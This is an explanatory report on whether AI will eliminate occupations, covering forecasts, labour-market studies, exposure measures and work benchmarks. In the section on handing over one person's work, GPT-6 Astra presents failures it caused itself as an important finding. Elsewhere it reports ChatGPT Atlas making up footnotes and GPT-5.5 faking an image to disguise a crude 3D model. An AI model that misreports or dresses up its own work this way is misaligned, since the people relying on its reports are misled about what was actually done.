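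### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Radiology seemed ideal for deep learning because the images were already digital and hospitals had large archives of labelled examples.

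American hospitals instead tried to hire more radiologists. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that radiologist vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, adds that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016 while using many AI tools.

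Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast about AI, but not of the advice to stop training people. A student who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025 or 2026, so the advice made sense only if few radiologists would be needed by then.

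Part of the error was about what radiologists do. One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talked to patients and other doctors, supervised scans and taught. If AI did all the interpretation and radiologists spent the saved time on their other duties, each could handle about 56 percent more cases. The number of jobs would fall only if demand grew by less than that, and cheaper or faster scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

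The forecast was also wrong about what AI could do. Mousa notes that most radiology tools detected particular conditions on particular kinds of scan, and often performed worse in hospitals than in tests. A hospital could therefore own several good tools and still need someone to read the whole image. A more general AI system could overcome this limit but still leave radiologists with their other tasks, so whether the occupation ended would still depend on demand, liability and how hospitals divided the remaining work.

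### Forecasts still open

Official forecasters are much more cautious about predicting that occupations will disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US telephone operators to fall by only 29 percent between 2025 and 2035. At that pace, the occupation would take about 68 years to lose 90 percent of its 2025 workforce. The number fell much faster between 2011 and 2025. At that earlier rate, about 1,200 operators would remain in 2035 instead of the projected 2,500.

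Whether either number counts as elimination depends on the starting point. Employment in 2025 was already about 99 percent below its mid-century peak, so forecasters could correctly say both that the occupation had practically disappeared and that it would lose less than a third of its remaining workers in the next decade.

The bureau also expects word processors and typists to be among the fastest-shrinking occupations, but not to disappear by 2035. Their disappearance would be a doubtful case of automation, because although software made typing easier, much of the work passed to people who now type their own documents.

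The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", has made a much bolder forecast about AI researchers. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three years earlier, AI Impacts' respondents had put the automation of AI researchers more than 27 years away.

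The main evidence for the new date is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Results from tests of AI on open-ended research are more mixed. Even if the forecast comes true, employment data may not show it, because the US occupational classification groups AI researchers with other computer scientists. A company might also keep its researchers for some time to choose projects or check results.

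The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and forecasters with good records, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In one of the first rounds, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. This forecast is easier to check than one about automatable tasks, but AI could assist with every hour of a job without replacing anyone.

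The panel has tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations in late 2025.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that one of the panel's headline results misdescribes the survey question. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress best matched what had happened. The institute reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030.

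The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23 percent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid. Both would answer 23 percent, though only the second thinks there is a real chance of rapid progress.

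### Capability, adoption and wording

| Forecast | What happened | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem by 2050 (2023) | AI solved such problems in 2026 | Capability arrived sooner |
| AI outperforms truck drivers by 2027 (2016) | Respondents in 2023 moved the date to about 2035 | Capability, if the later date is right |
| 37 occupations are fully automatable (2013) | None had been fully automated by 2016 | Capability and adoption |
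| AI does better than radiologists in five to ten years (2016) | Demand for radiologists reached a record in 2025 | Capability and the rest of the job |
| AI can do 40 percent of paid tasks by 2023 (2018) | Nobody can say | Wording |
| Machines can do every task by 2047, every job by 2116 (2023) | Both dates are still open | Wording |

Forecasts of AI capability erred in both directions. Respondents expected AI to take decades longer in mathematics than it did, while the dates for truck drivers kept moving later and radiology tools remained narrower than Hinton expected. Forecasters therefore can't correct for past mistakes by moving every date earlier or later. They might do better by treating office work and physical work separately, though a radiologist's job involves a good deal of both.

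Errors about adoption are more predictable, because employers can't use a machine before it exists and usually take years to replace people once it does. A forecaster who confuses a machine's arrival with its adoption will nearly always expect job losses too soon. How much too soon is harder to predict, because the delay varies. United Air Lines took 14 years to remove the third crew member from its 737s, while AT&T took about 60 to replace its local operators. Software may spread faster than either change did, but no occupation has yet gone through the whole process with modern AI.

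Wording is the easiest source of error to fix. A forecast can specify whether it concerns feasibility or employment, which tasks count, and who will judge the result. Even AI Impacts, which defined its terms carefully and told respondents to ignore adoption, got dates 69 years apart from two questions that should have had nearly the same answer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term HLMI, but for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Its forecasters gave a median date of 2030. People could easily compare that with AI Impacts' 2047 without noticing that only AI Impacts' definition includes physical work.

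Forecasters also get very little practice at predicting the end of an occupation. At the historical rate, automation would eliminate about one of the 867 occupations on the current US list every 19 years, so a careful forecaster might see only one or two of the events that would test their skill in a whole career. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have had a perfect record by predicting in 2013 that all 37 of Frey and Osborne's occupations would survive until 2016.

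According to the AI Futures Project, people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Accurate predictions of that year's benchmark scores therefore gave almost no indication of who was right about when AI would match people across all their work, let alone when an occupation would end.

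## AI at work and in employment data since 2022

No occupation with good data was close to elimination by AI in late 2026. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that computer programmers had the highest measured use of AI, at 75 percent of their work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records and found that employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. The clearest losses were among workers aged 22 to 25, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

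### Measuring what AI already does

Older exposure scores estimate what AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory instead measure "observed exposure", which combines these scores with records of how people use Claude.

A task counts towards observed exposure only if its earlier score was above zero and people used Claude for it at work often enough in the records from August and November 2025. Uses get full weight when Claude does the task by itself and half weight when it helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

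Suppose a job has four tasks that take equal time. Claude does one alone and helps a person with another. It could speed up the third, but nobody uses it for that, and it cannot do the fourth. Observed exposure is then (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 37.5 percent.

Customer service representatives ranked second, behind programmers, and data entry keyers scored 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. No occupation scored above 75 percent, so none had nearly all its work covered. Across computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work but covered only 33 percent.

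A score of 75 percent does not show how many tasks are left for people. AI could be doing three quarters of the work alone and leaving the rest entirely to people. It could also be doing half the work alone and helping a person with the other half, in which case the job might need nobody once AI becomes a little more reliable.

A looser measure is the share of occupations in which people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. According to The Decoder, this share was 36 percent in Anthropic's first report, in February 2025. In the same report, only about 4 percent of occupations had use in at least three quarters of their tasks. By November 2025 the share at the one-quarter threshold had risen to 49 percent, according to the summary of later reports in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Some of the increase comes from having more data, because the newer figure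 pools several reports and counts a task if it appeared in any of them.

People may use AI for tasks it does poorly. Anthropic also calculated "effective coverage", the share of a worker's time spent on duties Claude could perform successfully. This was higher than the simple count of tasks for data entry keyers, medical transcriptionists and radiologists, and lower for teachers and software developers. Radiologists' high score presumably comes from reading and reporting on scans, but much of the reason hospitals keep hiring radiologists is their other work.

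*Working with AI* (2025), a similar study by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, matched work activities to 200,000 conversations people had with the company's Copilot chatbot in 2024. It found the greatest overlap for interpreters and translators. Microsoft said the results did not indicate that AI could fully perform any occupation. That statement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because chatbot conversations show what people ask for help with, and a company that replaced a whole department with its own AI system would not appear in them.

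All these measures are also somewhat out of date. The records of use end in 2025 or earlier, and observed exposure still relies on judgements from early 2023 about what a language model could do. A task that scored zero then still counts as zero, even if newer models can do it and people often use AI for it. Only about 3 percent of Claude use was for such tasks, so this mattered little in 2025, but it will matter more as AI improves.

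### OpenAI's estimate that 18 percent of jobs are at high risk

Exposure does not determine what happens to a job, since demand may grow or the law may require a person. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, tried to allow for this. The study, which OpenAI published in April, sorts 921 US occupations by three criteria:

- how much of the work AI could affect
- whether the job needs a person for physical work, for care and teaching, or to take legal responsibility
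- how much more customers would buy if the price fell

Jobs at high automation risk have high exposure to AI, little need for a person, and too little extra demand to make up for the labour saved. Jobs that will "reorganize" also have too little extra demand, but still need people for important tasks.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Work AI could affect | Work that shows up in ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
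|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67% | 15% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 72% | 23% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

Richmond warns that these categories are not forecasts of job losses. So far, unemployment has risen most among workers in the group expected to change least. ChatGPT use is highest in the high-risk group, but there it covers only about a quarter of the work that AI could affect. The usage figures come from consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, so they leave out AI that companies have built into their own systems.

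A more basic weakness is that the classification relies on OpenAI's own models to judge whether each occupation needs a person and how demand would respond to a 10 percent fall in price. The models' answers about demand roughly agree with the few published estimates, but most of those answers have no independent check. Richmond calls them approximations. The 18 percent is therefore useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but not for estimating how many will disappear.

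Some measures rank court reporters among the five occupations most exposed to AI, but most US jurisdictions still require a person to certify the transcript. If they keep that rule, the occupation could survive even with AI doing nearly all the transcription.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed employment evidence comes from ADP, which processes pay for over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

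Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as much as in the others (1 − 89/110). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Even this group is far from elimination. A fall of 11 percent in 43 months is about 3 percent a year. At that pace, losing 90 percent of the jobs would take about 70 years. But the decline could speed up, and it may be spreading to slightly older workers. ADP Research reports that employment of people aged 26 to 30 in highly exposed jobs fell 2.1 percent in the year to July 2026, while it grew 1.8 percent in the least exposed jobs.

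Several findings suggest that AI is part of the cause. Young workers lost jobs mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, with no such decline in occupations where Claude mostly helps people. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms.

When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google attributed the result to interest rates, and other critics blamed overhiring by technology companies or remote work (Fortune, 2026). Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the result. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked.

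Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at the knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

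The timing is also consistent with other causes. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, but the first 13 only reversed that gain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, reports that with the strictest controls the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier losses probably had other causes.

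The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

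Hiring of young people into exposed office jobs has therefore probably weakened, but the size of the change across the whole economy and AI's share in it are uncertain. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

### Why other studies found less

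Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found a very different result in Denmark. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had neither gained nor lost pay or hours relative to non-users, and the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users saved only around 3 percent of their working time, so a large effect would have been surprising.

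This only partly conflicts with the American payroll study. The Danish comparison follows people who already had jobs, and the payroll study also found no comparable losses among experienced workers. The Danish data also end in 2024, before much of the American gap appeared.

Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment instead, using the monthly US household survey, and found no clear rise among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would easily have picked up mass layoffs. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent.

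But unemployment data are a poor measure of how many young people fail to get jobs, because people who have never worked have no previous occupation to report and those who go back to college do not count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate for exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

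The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for change across the whole labour market. Its researchers explained for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a smaller share of people should be working in the occupations most at risk. In 2025 they found that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that the mix was changing much as it did in the early years of the personal computer and the internet. A Yale analysis from October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither result rules out the loss that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample.

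Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about how new graduates are faring in the job market. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment that summer, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees.

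Both can be right, since Fairlie and Wu's main results cover graduates of every subject. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed degrees, a drop of 5 percentage points in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point. Some of those without jobs may also have entered further study. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking work in lower-paying industries, a shift that unemployment figures do not show.

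The newest evidence concerns AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely each public company's share price moved with weekly agent use, and treated a close link as a sign of exposure. Companies one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, the difference was 4.7 percent. The difference was mainly in junior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones.

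That result fits the payroll data but relies on share prices, a very indirect measure. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may expect trouble at the same companies for other reasons. Companies can also cut job postings without cutting jobs. Still, Tsyvinski found no such link for AI use in general once agents were taken into account. If that holds up, studies of chatbots may be a poor guide to the effect of agents.

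Researchers also disagree about pay. Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment (Edlich and Slok, 2026, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay, but their data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and tips, so they could understate any fall in earnings. However, the 24 percent decline that Edlich and Slok report for exposed service workers is so large that something besides AI probably contributed.

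### Three occupations to watch

Translators, customer service agents and programmers are among the occupations that people most often expect AI to eliminate. These approximate 2024 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also include software developers, because their work overlaps with programming.

| Occupation | US jobs | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 75,000 | $59,000 |
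| Customer service representatives | 2.8 million | $43,000 |
| Computer programmers | 121,000 | $99,000 |
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $133,000 |

**Translators.** Machine translation was in wide use long before ChatGPT, yet the number of US interpreters and translators grew from about 64,000 in 2012 to 75,000 in 2024. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared US areas with different levels of Google Translate use. They estimated that without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

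Software now often writes the first draft of a routine translation, and a person corrects it. This can reduce a translator's income without ending the job. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, over a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and more than four in ten said it had reduced their income. People with a complaint may have been more likely to answer, and the union's translators mostly work on books, so these shares may not hold for all translators.

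People still interpret in courts and hospitals, certify legal documents and translate literature. The official category combines interpreters, who work with speech, and translators, who work with text. Written translation could therefore disappear as a job while the category survived. The payroll data would not show this loss either, because they cover only full-time employees and many translators are freelancers.

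**Customer service agents.** AI now answers many routine customer questions by chat and, increasingly, by phone. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of a remote agent, but notes that many customers prefer to talk to a person. OpenAI's framework leaves that preference out of its test for whether a job needs a human, so it may overstate the risk to this occupation.

In the ADP data, the number of customer service representatives under 30 has fallen noticeably since ChatGPT's release, while the number of older ones has grown. Employers may be keeping experienced agents for disputes and unusual cases while AI takes the simple calls that beginners used to learn on. Klarna, a payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 it began hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered.

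This is the largest of the three occupations, and a 90 percent cut would eliminate about 2.5 million jobs. However, agents leave their jobs often, so employers could reduce the workforce quickly without dismissing anyone.

**Programmers.** The number of computer programmers has fallen faster than that of translators or customer service agents, but mostly for reasons other than AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were about 344,000 programmers in 2012, 147,000 in 2022 and 121,000 in 2024. The number fell by about 8 percent a year in the decade before ChatGPT and 9 percent a year afterward. Changes in the bureau's methods make the comparison rough, but the rate of decline shows no sharp change after ChatGPT's release.

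In the official classification, programmers write and test code, often to someone else's design, while software developers also work out what the program should do. There are 14 times as many developers as programmers. If employers now expect one person to do both jobs, the programmer category could empty because most of its work has moved to developers. It would be a mistake to count that as elimination by AI.

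AI could still hurt developers. In the ADP data, employment has fallen substantially among developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly among those in their late twenties and early thirties, but it has grown among older developers. In Britain too, demand is shifting towards experienced workers and jobs directly connected to AI, according to Fortune's *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says* (2026).

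Developers still decide what to build, check the code and answer for its failures, but these tasks may not protect their jobs for long. Eloundou and colleagues rated two of a developer's tasks, training users and meeting with management, as harder for AI, and Richmond notes that AI can now do both in some formats.

Narrower office jobs may disappear sooner. Data entry keyers mainly read documents and type in their contents, and Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of this job well. There are also few typists left. If either occupation disappeared in the next decade, AI would have completed a decline that began long before AI could do the work.

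### What employment counts miss

A stable headcount cannot show that AI has left an occupation unharmed, because an employer who needs less work from people can cut their hours or pay before cutting jobs. The payroll study counts a full-time worker as one job whether they work 50 hours a week or 40. It does not cover freelancers, and national statistics still count a translator as employed if their pay per page falls by half.

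Layoffs are not a reliable guide either. CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in August fell to their lowest level in 4 years* (2026) reports that job cuts had declined that year even though hiring was weakening. A company that blames AI for a layoff may be correcting earlier overhiring, and investors may prefer the AI explanation. Another company may replace people with AI without saying so.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment claims to track job losses in occupations exposed to AI, which avoids relying on what companies say. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this team's work as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California. But claims only count people who had a job and lost it, and in the national payroll data the employment losses came almost entirely from reduced hiring.

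If employers stopped hiring for an occupation altogether, the time it took to disappear would depend on how quickly its workers left:

| Workers leaving each year | Years to lose 90% | Years to lose 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 20% | 10 | 21 |
| 40% | 4.5 | 9 |

These figures assume that the same share of workers leaves every year. In practice, the remaining workers would be older and might leave at a lower rate until they reached retirement age. With 10 percent leaving each year, an occupation that stopped hiring in January 2025 would still have had over 80 percent of its workers in late 2026, and its employment figures would look much like those of an occupation in an ordinary slump.

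## Occupation counts compared with other measures of AI progress

An employment count can stay almost level for years after AI has taken over much of an occupation's work, so researchers have built tests of the work itself. By late 2026, the best scores ranged from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent, depending on the work tested and who judged it.

### Freelance projects and office documents

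The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to testing whether AI could replace a person hired for a job. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collected finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two groups narrowed 550 projects to 240, covering 23 kinds of work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours, and the median price was $200.

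An AI system receives the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client ordered. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that a majority accepts.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent, or 51 projects, one more than GPT-6 Astra.

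Part of the rise came from better test conditions. The first systems had one hour and $30 per project. By July 2026, systems had up to 24 hours and at least $50, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3 percent and Opus 4.8 8.3 percent under these conditions, so the models must also have improved a great deal. Fable 5 had a larger budget than either, $150 per project, because it costs more to run.

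Human judges make the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge tuned on older models. The AI judge overstated automation almost threefold, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model of the room was crude. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which AI systems still do badly.

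Even a score of 100 percent would not mean that AI could replace every freelancer. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical work, or results that take months to judge, and most occupations include at least one of these. Its set of projects is also fixed, so it does not reflect changes in the market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Freelancers may be selling rather different work by the time AI can do all 240 projects.

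OpenAI's GDPval covers more occupations but uses smaller pieces of work. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI chose 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie.

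When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. This did not mean that AI could do three quarters of the work in those occupations, because each task comes with full instructions and the AI never has to ask what the client wants or respond to criticism. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would mainly lead professionals to delegate more and spend more time planning and checking.

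Later GDPval scores are harder to interpret. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, lists five models that scored between 79 and 86 percent on the public tasks but 58 to 65 percent on an extended set. Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the extended set. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone does not easily explain the change in ranking. Some companies may have trained their models on tasks similar to the public ones, in which case the public scores exaggerate what the models can do for a new client.

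The choice of tasks matters even more. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, trading and law. The best score was 12 percent when they released it on 1 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had raised it to 19.3 percent by the end of the month. Some failures occurred because safety filters stopped the models from attempting the work. Test results from the same season could therefore put the share of professional tasks that AI can do at 80 percent or 20 percent, depending on the tasks chosen.

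### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task and fits a curve relating that time to AI's success rate. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. The original study used 170 tasks in software and research, and in early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* forecast that the best model's horizon would reach about a day by the end of the year.

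The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to look at a screen and use a mouse, so a model that could handle five-hour programming tasks might manage only three to eight minutes of this work. It also reports that these shorter horizons have been growing at about the same rate as those for programming, doubling roughly twice a year.

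*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* tests a much wider range of text-based tasks. Its researchers took tasks from the O*NET database, wrote realistic examples and had people with experience in the job rate the AI's answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeds if it scores at least 7, meaning a manager would find it minimally sufficient without any editing. The July 2026 version draws on over 60,000 ratings of more than 6,000 tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

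Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. In the March 2026 version, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60 to about 52 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with length. AI could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Time horizons may therefore work well for software and badly for most other jobs.

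When task length has so little effect on success, a modest improvement can also look enormous. According to the March version, success on tasks of three to four hours rose from 50 to about 65 percent over those five quarters. The same improvement lengthened the 50 percent time horizon from three or four hours to a week. AI still failed at the week-long tasks half the time, but someone who heard only about the horizon might conclude that it had gone from doing half a day's work to doing a week's.

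The July version projects that, if the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030. At those rates, AI would still often fail at least one task in a working week. If a job involves 20 such tasks a week and AI's failures are independent, AI would complete all 20 in about 8 percent of weeks at the lower rate and about 54 percent at the higher rate. A person would have to find and fix the mistakes, or the employer would have to accept them.

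| Test | What the score means | First score | Latest score or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) |
| GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's | Just under 50% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | Answers a manager would accept unedited | About 60% (models of spring 2024) | Over 70% (models of summer 2025) |
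| METR time horizon | Task length at 50% success | About an hour (early 2025) | About a day (forecast for the end of 2026) |

### Handing over one person's work

Standard tests need tasks that many judges can mark the same way. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried a less rigorous test in early 2026. He asked AI to do three tasks from his own workplace, and it failed at all of them.

Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model. The site worked, but its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text to one site but made up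 the footnotes.

Ho estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each task well enough for him to use the result: late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for publishing an article, and late 2028 or early 2029 for writing one. He did not expect to lose his job in 2029. If AI could write good interview questions, for example, he and his colleagues would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the interview. Ho thinks work can shift like this for a surprisingly long time, and that people who describe a job as "just doing Y" will predict its automation too early.

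Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI later expanded the test, giving six models 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models in November, and again none met the standard for employees.

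In some of the tasks, AI models did research on AI. They could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding. An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the mistake, but someone who read only the finished report might have believed the finding.

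The tests come from one small organisation whose staff know AI unusually well, so they are weak evidence about nurses or accountants. The set of tasks also changes as AI improves. Hong and colleagues removed a task that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing whatever AI can do, the average score could stay at 65 percent while AI takes over more of the work. Reporting how many tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would avoid this problem.

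### Growth, wages and faster research

Economic statistics are closer than occupation counts to what most definitions of transformative AI describe. The labour share, for example, is the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of an economy's income, and AI then raises output by half while total pay stays the same. The labour share falls to 40 percent (60/150). This could happen without anyone losing a job, so a count of lost occupations would not show it.

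But the labour share also changes with rents, with the power of large firms to set prices, and with how statisticians treat the income of the self-employed, so a fall of a few percentage points would be poor evidence about AI. A fall of 20 points within a decade would be much harder to explain in other ways, but by then AI's effects would be obvious without an indicator.

Economic growth has a similar weakness as a measure of AI progress. No large economy in 2026 was growing at anything close to the 15 percent a year in Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario. Smaller increases in growth are ambiguous, because building data centres adds to measured output before they run any AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, so growth could rise for this reason alone.

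Growth figures can also understate AI's benefits because they mostly leave out the value consumers get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI estimates that for generative AI, this value had reached $172 billion a year for American consumers by early 2026. That equals only about 0.6 percent of US output, even though generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Widespread use is therefore a poor sign of how much an economy has changed.

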